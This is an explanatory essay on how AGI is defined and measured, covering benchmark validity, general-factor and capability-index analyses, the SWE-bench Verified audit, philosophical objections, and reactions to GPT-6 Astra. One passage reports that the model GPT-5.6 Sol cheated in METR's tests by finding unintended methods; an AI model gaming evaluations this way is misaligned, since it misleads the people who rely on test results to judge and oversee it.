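Regnault's work shows that a circular starting point can be harmless. He knew his thermometers were flawed, but he could still learn from his results which ones to stop trusting. A definition of AGI that depends on tests is equally harmless if surprising results can lead people to change the tests or the definition. ARC Prize, for instance, replaced its puzzles after it became clear that models could raise their scores by practising on similar ones.

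The circularity between definitions and tests becomes a problem when no result could count against the definition. Enthusiasts can cause this by defining AGI as passing whatever tests the newest system passes, and sceptics can cause it by deciding that any test a machine passes didn't require intelligence. Either side can then explain every new score without learning anything from it.

A circular definition also does harm when people define AGI narrowly and then draw conclusions from the ordinary meaning of the words. Boring saw this happen with the army tests. The figure of fourteen applied only to intelligence as the tests measured it. But people took it to mean that most Americans' minds stopped growing at that age, although adults presumably keep gaining skill and knowledge all their lives.

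A reader can catch this mistake by replacing "AGI" with the speaker's definition. "We have AGI, so most office jobs will soon disappear" may sound plausible. If the speaker defines AGI as a full score on a set of games, the claim becomes "A system has a full score on a set of games, so most office jobs will soon disappear", which clearly needs more evidence.

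## Do AI tests measure anything beyond themselves?

A test can measure something beyond itself if its scores predict something that the test didn't contain. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. Half a century later, psychologists trusted the scale more than the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, write that if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment. They compare this with the thermometer, which people first checked against their sense of warmth and then came to trust over it.

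People could come to trust AI benchmarks in the same way. If a model solves 80 of 100 coding problems, a buyer knows only how it did on those 100. To predict how it will do elsewhere, the buyer needs evidence that models with higher scores also do better on other problems or at work.

### Four kinds of evidence

When psychologists agree on an outside measure of a trait, they can check a test simply by calculating how well its scores correlate with that measure. Many traits have no such measure, so psychologists have to derive several predictions from their understanding of the trait and see which come true. Someone who thinks a questionnaire measures anxiety can predict that high scorers will sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and that scores will have little to do with social class. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of such connections a nomological network. The more of its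 predictions come true, the more reason there is to think the questionnaire measures anxiety.

A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

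A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability. If a multiple-choice reasoning test and one that requires written proofs rank models in the same order, the format is unlikely to be the reason. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test also needs discriminant validity, which means it must agree less with tests of other abilities. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Correlations among three of its parts ranged from 0.23 to 0.31, but those parts' correlations with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. There was no sign that the test measured a separate social ability. An AI benchmark of social understanding would fail in the same way if it ranked models in the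 same order as a mathematics benchmark.

Predictive validity matters most to anyone who wants to use a score. As Cronbach and Meehl observe, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Some AI test scores can't predict anything useful, even in principle. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites a test of AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks, so an agent can get that score without ever booking a flight.

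A test can also pass the convergent check but fail the predictive one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an experiment in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed to measure people's attitudes. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, as psychological theory predicts. But when they ranked the models by behavior in matching tasks, the ranking didn't match the one from the questionnaires, and for sexism and racism it went in the opposite direction.

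### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues investigated how often benchmark makers look for such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers (%) |
|---|---|
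| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2 |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

A definition helps less if other researchers reject it. The reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, so about 41 per cent of the benchmarks have a widely accepted one (0.782 × 0.522). The figure for evidence of validity is also generous, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. Many of the researchers counted may have addressed the problem without solving it.

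These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the percentages are far off, many benchmarks came with no published reason to believe that they measure what their names suggest.

### Whether tests of different abilities differ

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested knowledge, reasoning, comprehension or summarisation, and 39 covered safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed.

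If the tests measured reasoning and knowledge as distinct abilities, scores on two reasoning tests should agree more than scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Often they didn't. Among the ability tests, only summarisation stood out.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers to individual questions and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. They scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved this score by only 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so distinguishing reasoning from knowledge helped no more than distinguishing one reasoning test from another.

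The method can detect a real difference. It found a gain of 0.062 between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Researchers created the second kind of test because the first couldn't identify overcautious models.

Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Some tests also seem to be mislabeled. The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known bias test, follows scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

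These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a much larger model tends to be better at everything. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly because older pupils tend to be better at both, but a teacher would still be right to teach the two subjects separately. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general tendency before comparing the tests. Still, their finding means that readers of a profile like the one Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5 can't assume that its separate scores for knowledge and reasoning measure two different things.

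### A general factor among models

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, they may have something like the general factor that psychologists find in people. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looks for such a factor in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. He treats the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests.

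His method, principal component analysis, puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, then finds the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. With five benchmarks and many models, this sum would account for about a fifth of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they separated the models in exactly the same way. For people's test scores, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

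| Models included | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Share of variation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90 |
| The same, after removing the effect of release date | 19 | 5 | 77 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor was strongest when every company was simply building larger models, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise. The evidence that a general factor exists is good, because it remains after he allows for newer models being better at everything. A larger study he cites, with 591 models, also found a strong general factor.

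The fall is much less certain. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks. With eight models, one shuffle in twenty still produced a factor of 61 per cent or more. Such figures would arise by chance even more easily with four models, so we can hardly tell from the 64 per cent for the last period whether the factor weakened.

He also finds that once he removes the general factor, the benchmarks mostly correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models improve at one thing at the expense of another. But the average would be about −0.25 (−1/(5 − 1)) whether or not models make such trade-offs, because the five benchmarks count almost equally in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero.

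Even a strong general factor among models may not mean what it means among people. Companies build each model to beat the last, often on these same benchmarks, and train their models on much of the same text. Either practice could make scores rise together without any shared ability to reason. Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor in people too, but they know that it predicts school results, job performance and health. A general factor among models would similarly have to predict things outside the benchmarks.

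A general factor also describes how test-takers differ, not how much any of them can do. A batch of pocket calculators, some of them faulty, could show a strong general factor across addition, subtraction and division.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that ability has a single dimension. The practical reason for combining them, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, is that benchmarks tend to last only one to three years before models score near the maximum, so no single test can track progress for long.

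The index borrows its method from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability is ten points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, provided other models were tested on both kinds.

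Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The calculation has a definite answer even though each rating depends on the other. Sports leagues rate teams in the same way, by whom they beat, and those ratings can predict the next match. But a chess rating predicts only chess results, and the index could likewise predict benchmark scores well without predicting anything else.

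To test whether a capability score predicts performance on unseen tasks, researchers could leave out one benchmark and calculate every model's capability from the rest. They would use a few models' scores on the omitted benchmark to estimate its difficulty and how steeply scores rise with capability, then predict the other models' scores. These predictions would have to be more accurate than guesses based on release date, because release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each of Krakauer's five main benchmarks. A harder test would be to predict an outcome outside the benchmarks, such as the share of a model's finished projects that paying clients accept.

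The index is a worse guide to whether a model is human-level. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty cannot fit both. Early in 2026, for example, the leading models could answer many questions that most adults could not, but scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an ordinary adult would score far higher. No single number could describe both results, so the post extends the index to four abilities.

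### A rising score on a faulty test

SWE-bench Verified illustrates how a score can become a worse measure as it rises. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it hasn't seen. The name includes "Verified" because software developers screened the problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

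At least 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct repair that differed from the expected one, a model could repair every fault and still score only about 84 per cent. Contamination makes this worse. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, a good programmer who has never seen the problem will probably fail, while a model that remembers the published repair will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

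The earlier rise in scores was still informative. Models went from solving few of these problems to solving most of them, probably mainly because they got better at repairing this kind of fault. But the score never measured whether a model could decide what software to build or maintain it for years. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, which helped it find tests that were too strict but made it likely to miss tests that accepted wrong repairs.

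To separate skill from memory, researchers could collect faults that programmers reported after a model's training ended and see whether the model does as well on them as on older ones. If a new version improves only on the older faults, its makers have little reason to claim that it programs better.

### Why good results may not add up to generality

Reynolds argues in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* that a claim of generality would not follow automatically even if every benchmark passed such checks. He calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones projectible if the evidence justifies it for a stated purpose. A good benchmark may justify an inference to more questions of the same kind, but a claim about real work usually needs several inferences in a row, each of which must start from the previous one's conclusion.

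In one example, a model correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions when it receives the relevant documents, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in memos that a research program drafts. Both percentages could be correct even if a fifth of the checked memos were defective because the program had failed to find an important case. The benchmark didn't test whether the model could find the documents, and the lawyers checked only the citations that were in the memos.

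Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools searched trustworthy databases. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of answers.

The conclusions of two studies can't always be combined, even when both studies use the same systems and the same requests. Suppose the higher-scoring of two systems makes few errors, but most of them are omissions of important cases, which reviewers find hard to notice. The lower-scoring system makes more errors, but they are invented citations that any reviewer catches.

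| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Defective drafts that reviewers catch | 6 | 30 |
| Defective memos that remain | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1 | 3 |

Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90 per cent, and the system with the higher benchmark score produces fewer defective drafts. The prediction in the last row combines these two facts, but it puts the systems in the wrong order because 90 per cent is an average, and the catch rate depends on which system wrote the draft.

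Reynolds applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to claims about AGI. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. That fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Likewise, if a model passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning, it may have general ability, or it may be good only at short tasks in familiar formats with no other people involved. Both hypotheses predict the same scores, and adding a fifth subject in the same format wouldn't separate them. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the conditions they suspect are helping the model.

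Chen and colleagues could answer that they treat each success as separate evidence for general intelligence, not as a link in a chain. Reynolds accepts that agreement between separate pieces of evidence can strengthen a claim. But Desai and colleagues found an effect of shared formats, which suggests that tests in different subjects may be less independent than they look.

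## Is human-level performance enough to show intelligence?

Even if better tests removed these doubts and a language model performed as well as an educated adult on varied and unfamiliar tasks, some critics would still deny that it was intelligent. A forged banknote can look exactly like a real one and differ only in its origin. Likewise, these critics think a model's answers may look like an intelligent person's even though nothing intelligent produced them.

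Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this argument against Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that *Nature* published in February 2026. They add that recent claims of AGI weaken the term's original meaning, and that AI's effects on the economy are smaller than its test scores suggest.

### The same answers from different processes

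In 1964 two psychologists reported that they had trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen. A person who can do this can usually also say whether a statue counts as a person, but nobody would expect that of a pigeon. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. The example is a good reason not to rely on one kind of task. It is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, who rely on many kinds, because other tasks would reveal the pigeon's limits.

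*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, provides the reply's main experimental evidence. Six language models labelled 2,286 English-language news sites reliable or unreliable based on their homepages, without a definition of either word. The researchers compared these labels with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates sites on criteria such as accuracy and openness about ownership. The models correctly labelled between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, and two models labelled about a third of these unreliable. The models mislabelled reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites.

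Two of the models did nearly as well when they were given only a site's web address. On a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models were recalling what they had learned about each outlet in training. That is a poor way to judge today's front page, but people do it too, and most readers could rate a famous newspaper without opening it.

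Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in fact-checking followed the same steps as a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose five of six criteria for reliability, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The researchers could compare the results for 27 Italian sites. People and Gemini both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini gave weight to who owned and funded the site, which people often ranked last, while people gave more weight to tone and professional writing. Gemini classified as unreliable 77 per cent of the sites that people considered reliable.

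Loru and colleagues use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. In their experiment, people and Gemini chose different criteria, but the comparison hardly favours the people. Professional fact-checkers also look at ownership, and the participants' verdicts had no meaningful connection with NewsGuard's. If using different criteria from ordinary readers showed a lack of judgment, professional fact-checkers would lack it too. A ranking of criteria is also only indirect evidence of how a person or a machine reached a verdict.

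According to the reply, people also became less confident or withheld judgment when the evidence was mixed, while models stayed confident. This difference would be stronger evidence, but the study's main text reports no measure of confidence, and participants had to answer yes or no. Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, mentions 50 people and six models, but the study compared the people's procedure with only one model's. All the models are also older than the systems that people called AGI in 2026. A better experiment would use a current model, include professional fact-checkers and let everyone answer "I can't tell".

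### Original definitions and economic effects

According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, AGI originally meant robust and flexible ability in a wide range of environments, including new ones. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, later work by Goertzel, and a definition Marcus wrote with Hendrycks and others. They think economic definitions later weakened the term. But Gubrud's earlier definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military work.

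Legg and Hutter's measure also fits badly with the rest of the reply. It does not depend on how an agent earns its rewards, so it is the kind of behaviour-based definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject. The demand for robustness is still reasonable. A robust system performs well under a wider range of conditions, and researchers can test for that without first agreeing on what happens inside the machine.

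The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite two studies, first released in 2023, for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also cite a 2025 report that only a minority of firms had earned meaningful returns from AI. Finally, they cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, published in 2025, that AI would raise total factor productivity (the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. All of these sources predate the systems released in 2026.

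Even current economic figures would be weak evidence of intelligence, because economic effects also depend on how quickly firms adopt a technology. Direct tests of whether a machine can do a job avoid this problem.

### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published the best-known argument that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. The computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had proposed a similar idea in 1956. A Turing test lasts a limited time, so only a finite number of conversations are possible. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of that length and storing them all in a machine. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line.

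This machine would do as well as the people who wrote the conversations, though it only looks up text. Most people agree that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If so, passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. A longer test wouldn't help, because the programmers could in principle make a longer list.

Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. If only ten words could sensibly come next at any point, a conversation of 300 words could go in 10³⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't rescue the claim that behaviour guarantees intelligence, since an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. But it matters a great deal to anyone who treats behaviour as evidence. Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it, just as smoke is good evidence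 of a fire.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence is:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if intelligent) / P(result if not intelligent)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a system is intelligent, and a result is 90 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. The odds become 10 to 1. But if the developers trained the system on very similar questions, an unintelligent system might do almost as well. If the result were only twice as likely from an intelligent system, the odds would rise to just 2 to 9. Block's argument shows that the probability of getting the result from an unintelligent system isn't zero, but how large it is depends on what unintelligent machines can actually do.

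In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute. But a language model can't be Block's machine, because it is too small to store a separate reply for every conversation. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It must therefore use rules or patterns that each cover a great many cases. Critics need to argue that these are just a huge collection of shallow shortcuts, which is still possible.

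### What follows from knowing how the machine was built

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and compare them by their outputs. People formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose minds nobody fully understands. Engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do. He would accept that a machine had AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

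No machine could meet that condition, because its mechanism produces everything it does. The condition also wrongly implies that a mathematician would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained how her brain produces a proof.

"It predicts the next token" is also a very incomplete explanation. A model predicts the next line of a long division most reliably if it can divide. We can't tell from the training goal whether the model learned to divide or found a shortcut. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the Comment, told Johnson that the builders of these systems "do not understand why we were successful".

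Vannacci is right that people and machines start from different positions. Maudlin gives a good analogy on Daily Nous. In a grocery store, a quick look is normally enough to tell that something is a fruit, but a shopper who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit should look more carefully. She can then cut the fruit open, and the makers' intentions matter much less once she has seen the inside. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him by itself, he said no, so he would need evidence about how the machine works.

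Salvaggio makes the stronger accusation that engineers design language models to produce the signs from which people infer thought. He thinks it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. He blames functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers usually use the term for a different view, that a mental state such as a belief is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. A functionalist in this sense can deny that Block's machine has beliefs, because nothing inside it interacts in the right way.

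The charge of circularity is fair when the evidence is that a model sounds human. Developers train models on human writing and reward answers that people like, so a model would probably sound human whether or not it was intelligent. The charge is much weaker when success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. If a program plans bus routes that get the buses to school on time, the result isn't an illusion just because the program was built for that purpose. Salvaggio himself accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His examples of where the illusion matters are consoling a lonely person and writing about police brutality, where readers may care whether the writer has felt anything.

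### Six objections and what would test them

Chen and colleagues answer several objections to calling language models intelligent. Each of the six most important objections makes some observations more likely than others, so we can specify what evidence would count against either side.

| Objection | Would count against Chen and colleagues | Would count against the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Models only parrot | Models fail whenever a problem is unlike their training data | A model finds a method that is absent from earlier work |
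| They lack a model of the world | Researchers find only shortcuts that fail after small changes | Researchers find an internal model of a situation and show that answers depend on it |
| They lack a body | Models keep failing at reasoning that people learn from physical experience | Models without bodies match people at that reasoning |
| They lack agency | Models can't choose sensible aims when instructions run out | Models notice problems nobody mentioned and deal with them over weeks |
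| They learn inefficiently | Models can't learn a new job from the training that a new employee gets | Models learn it from that training and remember it |
| They are unreliable | Their confidence has no connection with their accuracy | Their errors are as easy to predict as an expert's |

Critics who call language models parrots say the models only recombine patterns from their training data, without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. In early 2026 the debate centred on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI had helped to solve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the solutions came mainly from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. According to a paper on some of these solutions, quoted in Leiter Reports' online discussion among philosophers, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*,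 the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it covers. Several earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already.

That dismissal doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no proof to copy. But people supplied the initial strategies, so it isn't clear that a machine found the decisive method. The result is strong evidence against the claim that models must fail on new problems, but weaker evidence against the claim that they recombine old ideas, which people also do. One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between known examples, but adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too.

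Another commenter there doubts that the distinction is useful. With 100 past examples and one measurement, a new example from the same source falls between the lowest and highest past values about 98 per cent of the time (99/101). With 1,000 independent measurements, it falls within the past range on all of them only about twice in a billion cases ((99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰). Text has many dimensions, so in a strict sense a model may be extrapolating nearly all the time.

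Chen and colleagues require only that a system with a world model can predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A model that predicts a glass would have survived a fall onto a cushion meets this requirement in one small case. On Daily Nous, Ali Hasan objected that Chen and colleagues don't address the philosopher John Searle's argument about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Block's machine raises the same difficulty, since its programmers could include answers about glasses and cushions. The requirement is a good way to test for a world model, but it's doubtful that it defines what one is.

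Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can look for a world model directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and never showed it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's next moves fitted the new position. The alteration matters because information can be present inside a model without affecting its answers.

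Good answers can also come from something much more fragile than an internal model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in New York. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and the directions became much worse when detours were added. A driver with an accurate mental map would have coped better.

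Simpler mechanisms also show that a model doesn't only repeat its training data. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions induction heads, small components that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has studied. When a word appears for the second time in a text, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to repeat it. If a story introduces someone called Zorbel Quint, the model can later complete the name after "Zorbel", even if the name never appeared in training. This is copying by a rule that works on new material, though it is a long way from showing general intelligence.

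These studies examined small or older models, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra works. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look like a model of each game, but they are outputs and may not reflect how Astra chooses its moves. To show that they do, researchers would have to change an entry and see whether Astra's play changed to match.

Chen and colleagues use the examples of an alien that communicates by radio and Stephen Hawking to argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that few experts think a body matters for its own sake. He said they think general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking's body did all his life. ARC-AGI-3 provides such feedback without a body, and Astra's near-perfect score in one harness suggests that a system can adapt to a simple artificial world by acting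 in it.

Text may still leave out what people learn elsewhere. A commenter on Leiter Reports says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from written decisions and judges often have reasons they don't write down. Another commenter describes models that drew a convincing possum but mislabeled its parts, such as by putting "ear" on a foot. A third replies that this is probably an engineering problem, caused by joining separately trained systems for images and language, and expects a solution within one to three years. If better engineering removes such errors, they are not good evidence that intelligence needs a body.

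Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that accurately answers any question it is asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent even if it never acted on its own initiative. Conner objects that it is at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. For example, an oracle could explain how to run a warehouse, but a warehouse manager must notice that deliveries have stopped before anyone asks.

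METR's tests provide evidence about only part of this. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in them, it found methods the testers had not intended, but the testers had still given it the task. Evidence about choosing aims would have to come from situations where there is no score to pursue.

The objection about learning is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. A child may have heard about 100 million words by the age of 13, and large models train on trillions. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took a single year. They are equally good at chess, but the second master would be the better choice for learning a new game quickly, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new games. Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a model can learn quickly after training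 on a large amount of data, but it doesn't show that the model would remember the game a month later.

As for reliability, Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. So errors alone don't rule out intelligence. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer she is unsure of, while a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. "Completely" is probably too strong, but researchers could easily test the claim by comparing how well calibrated people and models are on questions chosen before any model has seen them.

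Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and others, in which models remained accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes. If a model gives the right diagnosis with an X-ray and the same diagnosis without it, it wasn't using the X-ray. The right answer hid the wrong process, as the critics say it can, but the researchers could discover this without looking inside the model, by removing an input that a competent doctor would need.

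## One system judged by several definitions: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, some people called GPT-6 Astra AGI and others refused to, though they were mostly looking at the same published scores. Astra is therefore useful for comparing definitions of AGI: because everyone was judging the same system, their different verdicts must come from the definitions they used or how they applied them.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

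At a press briefing for Astra's release on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that he left it "up to the reader to decide". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) used as its headline. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a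 marketing term.

Brockman was vaguer about the model before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". The interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning after its release. Brockman answered that it is a detail whether a system keeps memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad of notes, as long as it learns from and adapts to its users. This is the closest he came to a definition, and although it could be tested, he didn't propose a test.

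Jensen Huang said without such hedges, in a post on X on 6 September, that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would follow.

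Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, had already reported in March that Huang thought AGI "has already been achieved". AGI that existed in March couldn't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang had changed his definition. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts the September post as Huang's third such declaration and notes that it didn't mention his earlier benchmark of a billion-dollar company.

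### How critics replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is close to Chollet's criterion, but with a child instead of an ordinary adult. One good example would confirm his prediction, though it would have to be a mental task, not a physical one such as tying shoelaces.

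Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either. Her objection to another OpenAI definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", is harder to answer: "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

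Gary Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. But a forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him calling Astra itself "pretty impressive". He was also pleased that it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he has recommended for years.

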